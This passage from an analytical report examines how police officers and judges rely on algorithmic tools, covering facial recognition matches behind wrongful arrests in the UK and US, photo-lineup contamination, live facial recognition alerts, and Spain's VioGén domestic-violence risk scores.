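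It is much less clear that officers would follow software more readily than a colleague. The best evidence that people favor algorithms over other people compares an algorithm's advice with the average answer of 5,000 strangers, which no officer on patrol receives. Howard and colleagues found no difference in influence between an algorithm and a single human adviser. A sergeant who looks at a poor image and says "that's him" may influence an officer as much as an alert would. If so, a colleague's second opinion will help only if the colleague judges the faces before learning the software's result or anyone else's opinion.

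Extra reliance in hard cases is not necessarily a mistake, since poor images may hurt the officer's accuracy more than the software's. Hua's participants still did worse than the system at every speed, so they would have done better by following it more often. Extra reliance is dangerous when the software is wrong, because the officer may not notice the error. Barragan and colleagues note that masks mainly cause facial recognition systems to miss true matches, and seldom to report false ones. With masked faces, the more common error would therefore be failing to identify a wanted person. But an officer who did receive a false match of a masked face would be less likely to reject it.

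Officers may not realise when a harder task is making them rely more on an algorithm. Participants who judged masked faces were as certain as everyone else, yet the algorithm's label changed many more of their answers. Telling officers to take extra care when they feel unsure might help someone who saw a face for two seconds and knows they guessed, but it would do little for someone like those participants, who didn't feel less sure.

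## How officers act on facial recognition matches

Participants in the face-matching experiments only had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. An investigator who receives a possible match must also decide whether to look for other evidence, drop the lead or arrest somebody. Inspectors, journalists and lawyers have documented some of these decisions. Their evidence is less controlled than an experiment's, but it concerns working officers and real arrests.

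### The inspection of forces in England and Wales

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), reported on retrospective facial recognition. Inspectors had visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including the Metropolitan Police, that spring. In its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS called the technology a valuable tool when officers use it appropriately, but warned that police must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

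Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, according to the inspection report quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, which "led to inappropriate investigative action".

A small number of cases could mean that over-reliance is rare, or that inspectors missed most of it. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology. Officers who skip further enquiries are also unlikely to record that they skipped them.

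Inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate a match, while less experienced ones often understood this less well. Experience did not help the passport officers who reviewed candidate lists, but their job was to compare faces, and doing that all day may not make someone better at it. A detective, by contrast, who has seen several promising leads turn out to be wrong has learned something about how far to trust one. Biometric Update notes that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search, so the results tend to go to the people least prepared to question them.

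Some of what inspectors found may reflect ignorance of the rules rather than automation bias. An investigator who believes that a match counts as evidence may think an arrest follows the rules, and a short course could correct the mistake. A course would do less for an investigator who knows the rule but finds the match so convincing that further enquiries seem pointless. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes much police use of the technology, says the inspection report describes officers who treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no follow-up enquiries. Either ignorance or automation bias could explain that behaviour.

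A Home Office survey of 779 Police National Database users, published at the same time, suggests that the ignorance is widespread. About a third either wrongly believed that a facial recognition match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users responded. They may have been unusually interested in the subject, in which case users as a whole know less about the law than the results suggest. Many respondents may also have been unhappy with their training. The question tested what users knew about the law, not what they did with matches. Some users who answered correctly may not check a suspect's alibi, while others may do so out of habit despite answering incorrectly.

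Audits ought to show whether forces are using the system properly, but most forces are not doing them as required. Each force must examine 1% of its facial recognition records. According to figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, the 43 forces in England and Wales fell into these groups:

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
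| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they had examined enough records. Police across the country make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so even if every force complied, the checks would cover only about 3,000 of them.

The software also returns more false matches for some groups than for others, and reviewers have to catch them. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the database's search software returned a false match. At a lower similarity threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. For black women it was 9.9%. If reviewers reject the same share of false matches for every group, the same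 disparity will remain among the matches they wrongly accept. To remove it, they would have to be far more careful with some faces than with others.

Police leaders raised the threshold in November 2024 after these tests, then lowered it later that month because officers were getting fewer useful matches. Inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Individual cases have become known in other ways. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles from his home.

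### Arrests without other evidence in the United States

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the fullest account of what American police do with facial recognition matches. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that used the technology, and 40 of those departments shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

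The figure of 15 out of 23 refers to departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once in a hundred cases would count the same as one that did it every time. But the finding includes arrests whether or not they turned out to be wrong, which makes it better evidence of ordinary practice than a list of wrongful arrests. In Florence, Kentucky, for example, police made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared.

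Some officers wrote about matches as if they proved a person's identity. Officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one police report, and wrote in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

The Post also described eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. According to Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, police failed to check alibis in six of those cases, failed to collect important evidence in five, disregarded the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Police therefore failed to look for evidence more often than they discounted evidence they had. Skitka similarly concluded that the students in the flight simulator mostly had not checked the gauges. The arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey was more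 like the strong form of automation bias, because DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.

Even a careful comparison of faces can identify the wrong person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a trained image examiner wrongly picked him out of hundreds of photographs that the software had returned. She later explained her choice in detail, citing the thickness of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair.

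In at least one of the eight cases, the software made no mistake. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after correctly identifying him as the man in a bank's security footage. But Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque that day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a similar, later case in Florida. A sex offender sent an undercover officer photographs copied from another man's Facebook page, and police searched for the face and arrested the man it belonged to. Both matches were correct, but the officers failed to check whether the man in the picture had committed the crime.

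### The Jacksonville cases

By 10 June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after an incorrect facial recognition match (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Two of them, Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson, became suspects after searches by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

Dillon's case is unusually well documented because he is suing. The following account comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), so it gives his side. The city has declined to comment on the lawsuit, News From The States reports.

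In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures to other agencies, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office ran them through a database of more than 38 million images, including driving licence photographs. According to O'Connell's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

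O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was him. In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six. O'Connell also asked for a search of licence plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. He applied for an arrest warrant in July without mentioning the plate search, the call or the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular customer. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

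The plate search was weak evidence of innocence, since Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. The manager's statement was much stronger, because few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles from home. If the complaint is accurate, O'Connell knew this before he applied for the warrant, so the arrest would be a commission error under the definition used here.

The case also shows how deference and confirmation bias can work together. O'Connell had no reason to suspect Dillon until the software matched him, so he cannot have accepted the match because it agreed with an existing suspicion. After that, he seems to have kept information that fitted the match and left out information that did not, much as selective adherence would predict. The Dutch officers who rejected odd recommendations about escape routes could compare them with their own expectations, but an investigator with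 an unknown face and no suspect has no such expectations to check a match against.

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes how investigators ran the face of a man who had sold a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles from Jacksonville, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the sale took place. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

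The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup, which officers showed to the witness and the witness's brother. The strength of the office's reply depends on how much evidence a lineup adds to a facial recognition match.

### How a false match contaminates a photo lineup

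In a photo lineup, an officer shows a witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Picking the suspect normally counts as evidence because a witness who was guessing would usually pick a filler. With six photographs, a guessing witness would pick the suspect one time in six.

That reasoning assumes that police came to suspect the person for some reason other than his face. Suppose instead that they searched for the culprit with facial recognition software, and he is not in the database. The software still looks for the most similar faces among millions, and it may find an innocent man who looks very much like him. An investigator accepts the match and puts this man's photograph in a lineup. The officer who prepares the lineup chooses fillers who resemble the suspect, either because there is no good enough picture of the culprit or because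 the officer doesn't think to use one. The suspect is then in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, while the fillers were chosen only because they look like the suspect.

The witness compares six faces with a memory of the culprit and picks the closest. Even an honest witness with a good memory may well choose the innocent man, because he really does look like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that when the software finds someone so similar, "Of course they're going to pick him." The investigator then appears to have two independent identifications, one from the software and one from the witness, but both rest on the same resemblance.

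The manager in Dillon's case wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her confidence may have been sincere, and it would have persuaded many investigators. The warrant application then described Dillon as the same person facial recognition had identified, which presented the agreement between the manager's identification and the facial recognition match as a reason to believe both.

Officers can steer a witness toward the person the software matched. St. Louis detectives investigating an attack on a security guard showed him a lineup that included Christopher Gatlin. The guard had suffered a brain injury in the attack and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture aside and pointed to another man. The detectives did not accept that choice, and one of them encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. When he settled on Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and had him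 sign the photograph. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later ruled the identification inadmissible, and prosecutors dropped the case.

The witness's first choice in the lineup contradicted the software, so the lineup had begun to work as a check on the facial recognition match. The detectives treated the contradiction as a problem with the witness.

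According to the ACLU of Florida, more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests involved a lineup in which a witness picked the wrongly matched person. Such lineups can still help. A witness who knows the culprit well may notice that the matched person's nose is different, and an investigator who listens can then drop the case. A lineup's value depends on how much more often witnesses pick the culprit than they pick an innocent person who resembles him.

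### A worked example: when the culprit is not in the database

As a hypothetical example, suppose police run 1,000 searches with images from security cameras, and the culprit's photograph is in the database in only 300 of them. A reviewer examines each candidate list. When the culprit is on file, the reviewer picks him 80% of the time, somebody else 5% of the time and nobody the remaining 15%. When he is not on file, the reviewer correctly rejects every candidate 90% of the time.

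| | Culprit in the database (300 searches) | Culprit not in the database (700 searches) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer picks the culprit** | 240 | 0 |
| **Reviewer picks an innocent person** | 15 | 70 |
| **Reviewer picks nobody** | 45 | 630 |

The reviewer makes the right decision in 870 of the 1,000 searches, but 85 of the 325 people picked (26%) are innocent. If the culprit were on file in only 100 of the searches, an equally good reviewer would pick 80 culprits and 95 innocent people, so more than half of those picked would be innocent.

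Suppose, in the original example, that police put each of the 325 people in a lineup. Witnesses pick the suspect 60% of the time when he is the culprit and 40% of the time when he is an innocent lookalike. They will pick 144 of the 240 culprits and 34 of the 85 innocent people. Of the suspects picked by both the software and a witness, 19% are still innocent.

The general rule is that a check multiplies the ratio of guilty to innocent suspects by the ratio of the two rates at which the check confirms them:

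guilty : innocent after the check = (240 : 85) × (60% : 40%) = 144 : 34

The lineup multiplies the ratio of culprits to innocent people by only 1.5. Suppose police instead look for phone records placing the suspect at the scene, and find them for 60% of culprits but only 2% of innocent people. This check multiplies the ratio by 30. It confirms the same 144 culprits as the lineup but only about two innocent people, so about 1% of the confirmed suspects are innocent. The phone records are much better at ruling out innocent people because whether someone was at the scene doesn't depend on what they look like.

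Real searches often find nobody. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that police in Scotland made 4,006 retrospective searches across two databases and got positive matches from 81, or 2%. A search can also fail because the picture is poor, so this figure does not establish how often the culprit was missing from the databases. When matches are this rare, even reviewers who are right 99% of the time may not be accurate enough. If they wrongly picked somebody in 1% of searches, about 40 matches would be false, roughly half the total. Nothing suggests that they did so.

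In London, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in the year to March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them, 2,126 with facial recognition software. New Statesman reports that Mike Neville, a former detective, obtained these figures and uses them to argue that the force should spend more on people and less on software. The figures don't show which method was more accurate, because they count an identification whether or not it later proves wrong.

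### What the known wrongful arrests cannot show

The fifteen wrongful arrests since 2019 cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody collects national figures on how many searches police make, how many return only innocent people, and how often officers reject all of those people. The Florida database that produced the match with Dillon handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and searches in which a detective rejects every candidate do not appear in lawsuits.

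In the known cases, an officer accepted a false match and police arrested the wrong person. These cases show how over-reliance can harm someone, and often how it happened. They don't show how common it is, because they leave out the false matches that officers rejected.

The count of 15 is also certain to be too low. Most American police departments don't have to report that they use facial recognition, and defendants may never learn that police used it to identify them. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified". Even the known cases took a long time to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. If such delays are common, many arrests from 2024 and 2025 are not yet publicly known.

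The cases also cannot show that these officers trusted software more than they would have trusted a person. Police arrested innocent people on weak identifications long before they had facial recognition. A database of American exonerations lists 986 since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total. A detective who arrests a man on a 93% match might also have arrested him if an anonymous caller had named him. But the software does change who can become a suspect, including someone 300 miles away with no connection to the place or the victim.

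### Scores and criminal records in a simulated search

An experiment can record rejected matches, which police records leave out. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants saw a security camera image of a real suspect and three candidates that software had supposedly found. They rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then chose the culprit or "none of them". The candidates were all lookalikes the researchers found online, so "none of them" was always the right answer.

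In the first task, each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The researchers shuffled the faces, so the scores were unrelated to how similar the candidates looked.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face with a higher score looked more like the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify it as the suspect's.

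In the second task, each candidate had a random biographical detail. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 participants who chose a candidate, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. Ratings differed less than in the first task, averaging 3.53 for the man with convictions and 3.14 for the veteran. The overall effect of the biographies on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

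The experiment can't establish whether a criminal record biases people more than a score does, because every face in the first task was white and every face in the second was black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, so they may have relied more on the biography for that reason. Stewart and Kukucka point this out. All three scores were also high. Someone who sees a score of 84 may think the software rated every face a likely match, and the result might have been different with a score of 40.

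The order of the faces may also explain the effect of the scores on the ratings. The candidate with 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, so participants may have rated the first face higher because of its position, much as fingerprint examiners favoured the print at the top of a shuffled list. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the position, though in police software the highest score and the top position usually go together.

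Participants do not seem to have read closely. The researchers had planned to screen people with an attention check, but only 21 of the 149 passed, so they kept everyone in. Twenty-two people accused a man who, according to the text beside his picture, was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that many noticed the word "prison" but missed that it gave him an alibi. A busy officer could make the same mistake, but the paid volunteers had less reason to be careful.

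About 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second accused an innocent person. No group saw the faces alone, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to the scores and biographies. Being shown three faces and asked which one did it may have been enough to lead people to accuse someone innocent.

The second task is still relevant to custody databases, where everyone has been arrested at least once. An officer who looks up a candidate may find a record that seems to fit the crime, and may then give the record more weight than the face. According to the Dillon complaint, an analyst in a 2015 Florida case sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history, although the software had assigned the match low confidence. Lynch maintained that the match was false. If officers respond as the participants did, they show selective adherence, meaning that they accept the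 software's suggestion most readily when the person already looks like a criminal from their record.

### How officers handle live alerts

Live facial recognition gives researchers something that retrospective searches rarely do, a count of the alerts that operators dismissed. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They analysed 42 alerts:

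| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Operators judged it credible, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Operators dismissed 38% of the alerts, so they were not approving them automatically. But 14 of the 22 people officers stopped had been misidentified. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 dismissed alerts. Even if every dismissal was correct, the operators caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening. Skitka's participants similarly tended to prefer action when a computer reported an emergency.

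The force's later results are far better. In the year to September 2025, ten of 2,077 alerts were false, and officers did not stop four of those ten people. Officers therefore wrongly stopped 0.3 people for every 100 alerts, down from 33 in the 2019 review.

Most of that improvement must have come from the software and how the force set it up, because so few false alerts were left for officers to catch. It is not clear that officers became any better at catching them. They left alone at most about half of the wrongly matched people in the trials, and four out of ten in 2024–25, though the second figure is based on very few cases.

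Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025). Ten alerts are too few to measure the size of any bias precisely, but the false alerts that officers have to catch are unlikely to be spread evenly across racial groups.

The BBC reported that none of the false alerts led to an arrest. One likely reason is that the person is standing in front of the officer, so he can show identification and the officer can compare his face with the watchlist picture again. In a retrospective search, the innocent person usually learns of the match when officers come to the door, and by then the investigator has a warrant and perhaps a witness. The chance to dispute a match does not always help. Dillon described his scar over the telephone to no effect, and officers near London Bridge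 still threatened Shaun Thompson with arrest.

Police forces publish the number of arrests more often than the number of alerts that officers dismissed. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. There were more than twice as many alerts, and nearly all of them were correct. Police do not always want to arrest the people on a watchlist. They may stop a registered sex offender, for example, only to check that he is keeping to his conditions. An alert without an arrest therefore does not show that the officer overruled the software.

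Arrest figures also vary too much to reveal anything about officers' judgment. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 117 arrests from 2.2 million faces scanned in Essex over 2024 and 2025, and 44 from 1.7 million in London in the first four months of 2026. London's rate was about one arrest per 39,000 faces, compared with about one per 3,300 the year before. A change that large probably reflects who was on the watchlists, or what each figure counts, more than any change in how officers respond to alerts.

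## How officers and judges use risk scores and crime forecasts

An officer can often check a facial recognition alert by asking the person for identification, but there is no comparable way to check a risk score or crime forecast, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Studies have found that Spanish police nearly always keep the risk score that software gives a woman who reports a violent partner, while some police officers and judges elsewhere have ignored their tools or worked around them.

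### How VioGén grades a woman's risk

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for protecting women from violent partners and former partners. Police have used it since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. From 2019 the form had 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether his threats had escalated in the past six months. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms, reports that the software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. It then converts the total into a risk level, which until recently was negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

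The risk level determines how much protection the woman gets. Women with the lowest scores mainly receive follow-up calls, while those at extreme risk can get round-the-clock protection. Officers also reassess higher-risk cases sooner. Under the 2019 rules, they reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours and low-risk cases within 60 days.

The officer influences the score before seeing it by deciding which answers to enter. Under the current police rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), only police may fill in the form, not the victim. Officers are instructed to compare her account with those of witnesses, relatives and the man himself.

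### Where the 95% figure comes from

Critics of VioGén often point out that officers keep its score in 95% of cases. Eticas takes the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a study from that year. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for its 2024 investigation, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, but the article does not say whether it came from a new count.

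The officers in the 2014 study used a form that police have since replaced twice. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an account of how experts developed the system, a working group began revising the form in mid-2014 and tested a new one on 6,613 cases in 2015 and 2016. Another version followed in 2019.

Eticas writes at one point that 95% of officers decided not to change the score, which is different from saying that officers keep 95% of scores. If officers keep 95% of scores, each officer may be raising one in 20, or a few may be raising many while the rest raise none.

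Under the 2025 rules, officers may raise a score but not lower it, and Eticas described the same restriction in 2022. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and the case then counts as agreement.

Officers could keep 95% of scores, the figure that critics find alarming, whether they reviewed them very well or very badly. Telling which would require knowing how many scores were too low. Suppose that out of 1,000 scores, 50 are too low, 150 are too high and 800 are about right. Officers who recognised every mistake could correct only the 50 low ones, so they would keep 95%. But if 200 of the scores were too low, officers who kept 95% would have left at least 150 women with too little protection.

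It also misses officers who disagree with the score by changing their answers. Under the current rules, officers have up to 72 hours to fill in the form as often as necessary before the final report goes to court. An officer who finds the result too low might reconsider a "not known" answer, change it to "yes" and get a higher level. The record would then show that the officer kept the software's score.

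### What the repeat attacks and homicides show

The New York Times reported figures from Spain's Interior Ministry showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported being harmed again. At the time, Spain had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them in these two lowest categories. At those rates, about 6,000 to 11,000 of the cases in the two categories would involve another reported attack. The true number would be higher because many women do not report attacks.

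A low score does not guarantee safety, but these figures don't show that officers were wrong to accept one. If 8 of 100 women with negligible scores are attacked again, an officer needs a way to identify those eight beforehand. Raising all 100 scores would protect the eight but also take officers away from women at greater risk. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to know how often officers kept a score despite having evidence of danger that it did not reflect.

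The newspaper found the scores of 98 women who were later killed by a partner or former partner, and 55 of them (56%) had negligible or low scores. That doesn't by itself show that the system failed more often than it worked. Most women get low scores, so many victims would have them even if the system were fairly good at recognising danger.

If the scores were unrelated to homicide, the share of low scores among the women killed should match the share among all women. The homicides come from judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, and the share of low scores fell over time, so the table makes the comparison using Eticas' figures for 2015 and 2021 and the newspaper's for 2024.

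| Year used for comparison | Active cases scored negligible or low | Number expected among 98 homicides if scores had no connection with them | Estimated homicide rate at medium risk or above, compared with the two lowest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2015** | 94% | 92 | 13 times as high |
| **2021** | 87% | 85 | 5 times as high |
| **2024** | 83% | 81 | 4 times as high |

The actual number was 55, well below all three, so women with higher scores were much more likely to be killed. The size of the difference is uncertain because the shares describe active cases at one moment, after many women had been reassessed. Women with higher scores also got more protection, which may have prevented some homicides and made the scores look less informative than they were. The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

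Homicide is also rare. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed after an assessment. At that rate, most of the women rated as high risk would not be killed, even if the score were good.

Individual cases are better evidence of what officers knew. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours said the police had not interviewed them, and staff at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. The officer may have had little reason to raise the score because nobody had collected the evidence to justify it.

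Stefany González Escarraman's case looks more like over-reliance. In 2016 she told police that her husband had punched and choked her, and thrown objects that hit their three-year-old, and they interviewed her for about five hours. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and her husband killed her about a month later. The officers knew about the choking, but it is hard to say how clear the danger looked at the time, because police hear many accounts of serious violence and few of the women who give them are later killed.

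### The designers' defence and the Eticas critique

The people who built VioGén argue that it makes protection depend less on which officer is on duty. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the programme, told The New York Times that investigations used to rest on the individual policeman's experience. When an inexperienced young officer interviews a woman late at night, the VioGén form prompts him to ask about threats, weapons and jealousy, and the software weighs everyone's answers the same way.

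A 2017 study by the psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who helps run VioGén, and his team partly supports this argument. AlgorithmWatch reports that they measured the system's accuracy using the area under the curve and got values between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that a randomly chosen woman who suffered another attack would have a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not in about 66% to 80% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were random. The predictions are useful but far from certain, and these figures don't show how well the same officers would have done without the software.

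The ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. VioGén may have contributed to the fall, but Spain also changed its laws and policing. If more women now report less serious violence, that would also lower the percentage. A controlled trial would require denying some women an assessment, which Eticas acknowledges is a legal and ethical obstacle.

A standardised form does not remove the officer's subjective judgement. One woman told Eticas that police in one city refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. Police in another city treated her well, and VioGén rated her risk as high. A woman from southern Spain told The New York Times that she had repeatedly received low scores because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell officers everything. Her score rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her.

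Eticas argues that officers have in effect handed the decision to the software, since they seldom change the score. The example of 1,000 scores shows why the 95% figure cannot prove this. Eticas has stronger evidence that the answers entered in the form are unreliable. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the form, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022) quotes the Interior Ministry's reply that 31 interviews are insignificant compared with more than five million assessments. The women came from a network of survivors, so they may not be typical, but the ministry had refused to give Eticas the data for a larger study.

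Eticas also criticises the link between scores and police resources. The designers set the thresholds between levels to keep the number of women at each level proportionate to the protection that police could provide. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* says that the system gives only as many extreme scores as police resources allow. That is an exaggeration, because the thresholds are fixed numbers that do not change with police workload. The underlying criticism is sound, though, because a "low" score partly reflects a decision about how many women the police can protect. An officer who reads it purely as an estimate of danger will be too reassured.

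### How the system has changed

In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation that estimates the risk of homicide. It can raise the overall risk level automatically, and it flags some cases for judges and prosecutors as especially serious. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The software now makes some of the upward corrections that used to depend on an officer.

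A new version, VioGén-2, has been running since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The accompanying rules, which took effect in mid-2025, abolish the "negligible" risk level and leave four, from low to extreme. The Interior Ministry admits that the old label was hard to reconcile with the serious assaults later suffered by some women who had been given it. The rules also require officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to point out mistakes.

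The ministry says that the software does not learn from new cases or adjust its own thresholds, and officers can still raise the score but not lower it. Any new agreement rate would be hard to compare with the old 95% because the negligible level is gone. Officers can no longer raise a woman's risk level from negligible to low, so they could appear to override the software less often even if they were just as careful.

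### When one official's score becomes another's evidence

Police in the Basque Country use a separate tool, EPV-R, which has 20 questions and a maximum score of 48. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, some questions call for the officers' opinion, such as how jealous the man is and whether he or the woman comes from a non-Western culture. Like officers using VioGén, they may raise the result but not lower it. A chief inspector said they "normally increase" it, but the force keeps no count. Regularly increasing it would be the opposite of what the 95% figure suggests about VioGén.

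Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024), in *Judging the algorithm*, examined the accuracy of the original EPV, using results that its developers had published:

| | Tool said severe | Tool said not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Police had classed the violence as severe** | 129 | 140 |
| **Police had classed it as less severe** | 151 | 661 |

The tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52%. For a judge, who sees only the result, "not severe" was weak reassurance, since 17% of the cases with that result were severe, compared with 25% of all cases.

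The developers later revised the scoring, so these figures may not apply to the current tool. The tests also measured how well the tool recognised violence that had already happened, not whether it could predict future attacks.

The Basque police include the EPV-R result in the report they send to the judge, who may have an hour to decide on protective measures. Julián García Marcos, one of the three researchers, worked as an examining judge in the region for 14 years. He received the scores with little explanation and could not find out what they were based on. In one case, a man watched his former partner's home from a bench and rang her bell at night. The tool, which gives a lot of weight to weapons and physical violence, rated the risk as low. García Marcos considered it high and granted a protection order.

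He overruled the score, but he pointed out that a defence lawyer can use a low score to argue that the police see little danger. A judge who reads "low risk" in a police report may assume that a trained officer met the woman and reached the same conclusion as the software. If the officer only left the software's result unchanged, the judge may mistake one assessment for two independent ones. Police make the same mistake when they build a photo lineup around a facial recognition match and then treat the witness's choice as independent confirmation.

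VioGén results also go to judges and prosecutors. The judge who refused Escarraman a restraining order cited her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. In 2018 a judge in Castellón refused to stop a father's visits to his two young daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later the father killed both girls. VioGén's form at the time estimated only the risk of another assault on the mother. The ministry added an assessment of danger to children in 2019.

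Under the 2025 rules, the report to the court shows whether each indicator was marked yes, no or not known, so a judge can at least see when a low score comes from a form with many unknown answers.

### Officers who work around crime forecasts

Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin found much less deference when they observed a large American police department and a criminal court for *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021). Managers promoted predictive software as more objective and efficient than human judgment, but officers and legal professionals resented it and feared that it would devalue their skills and help managers monitor them.

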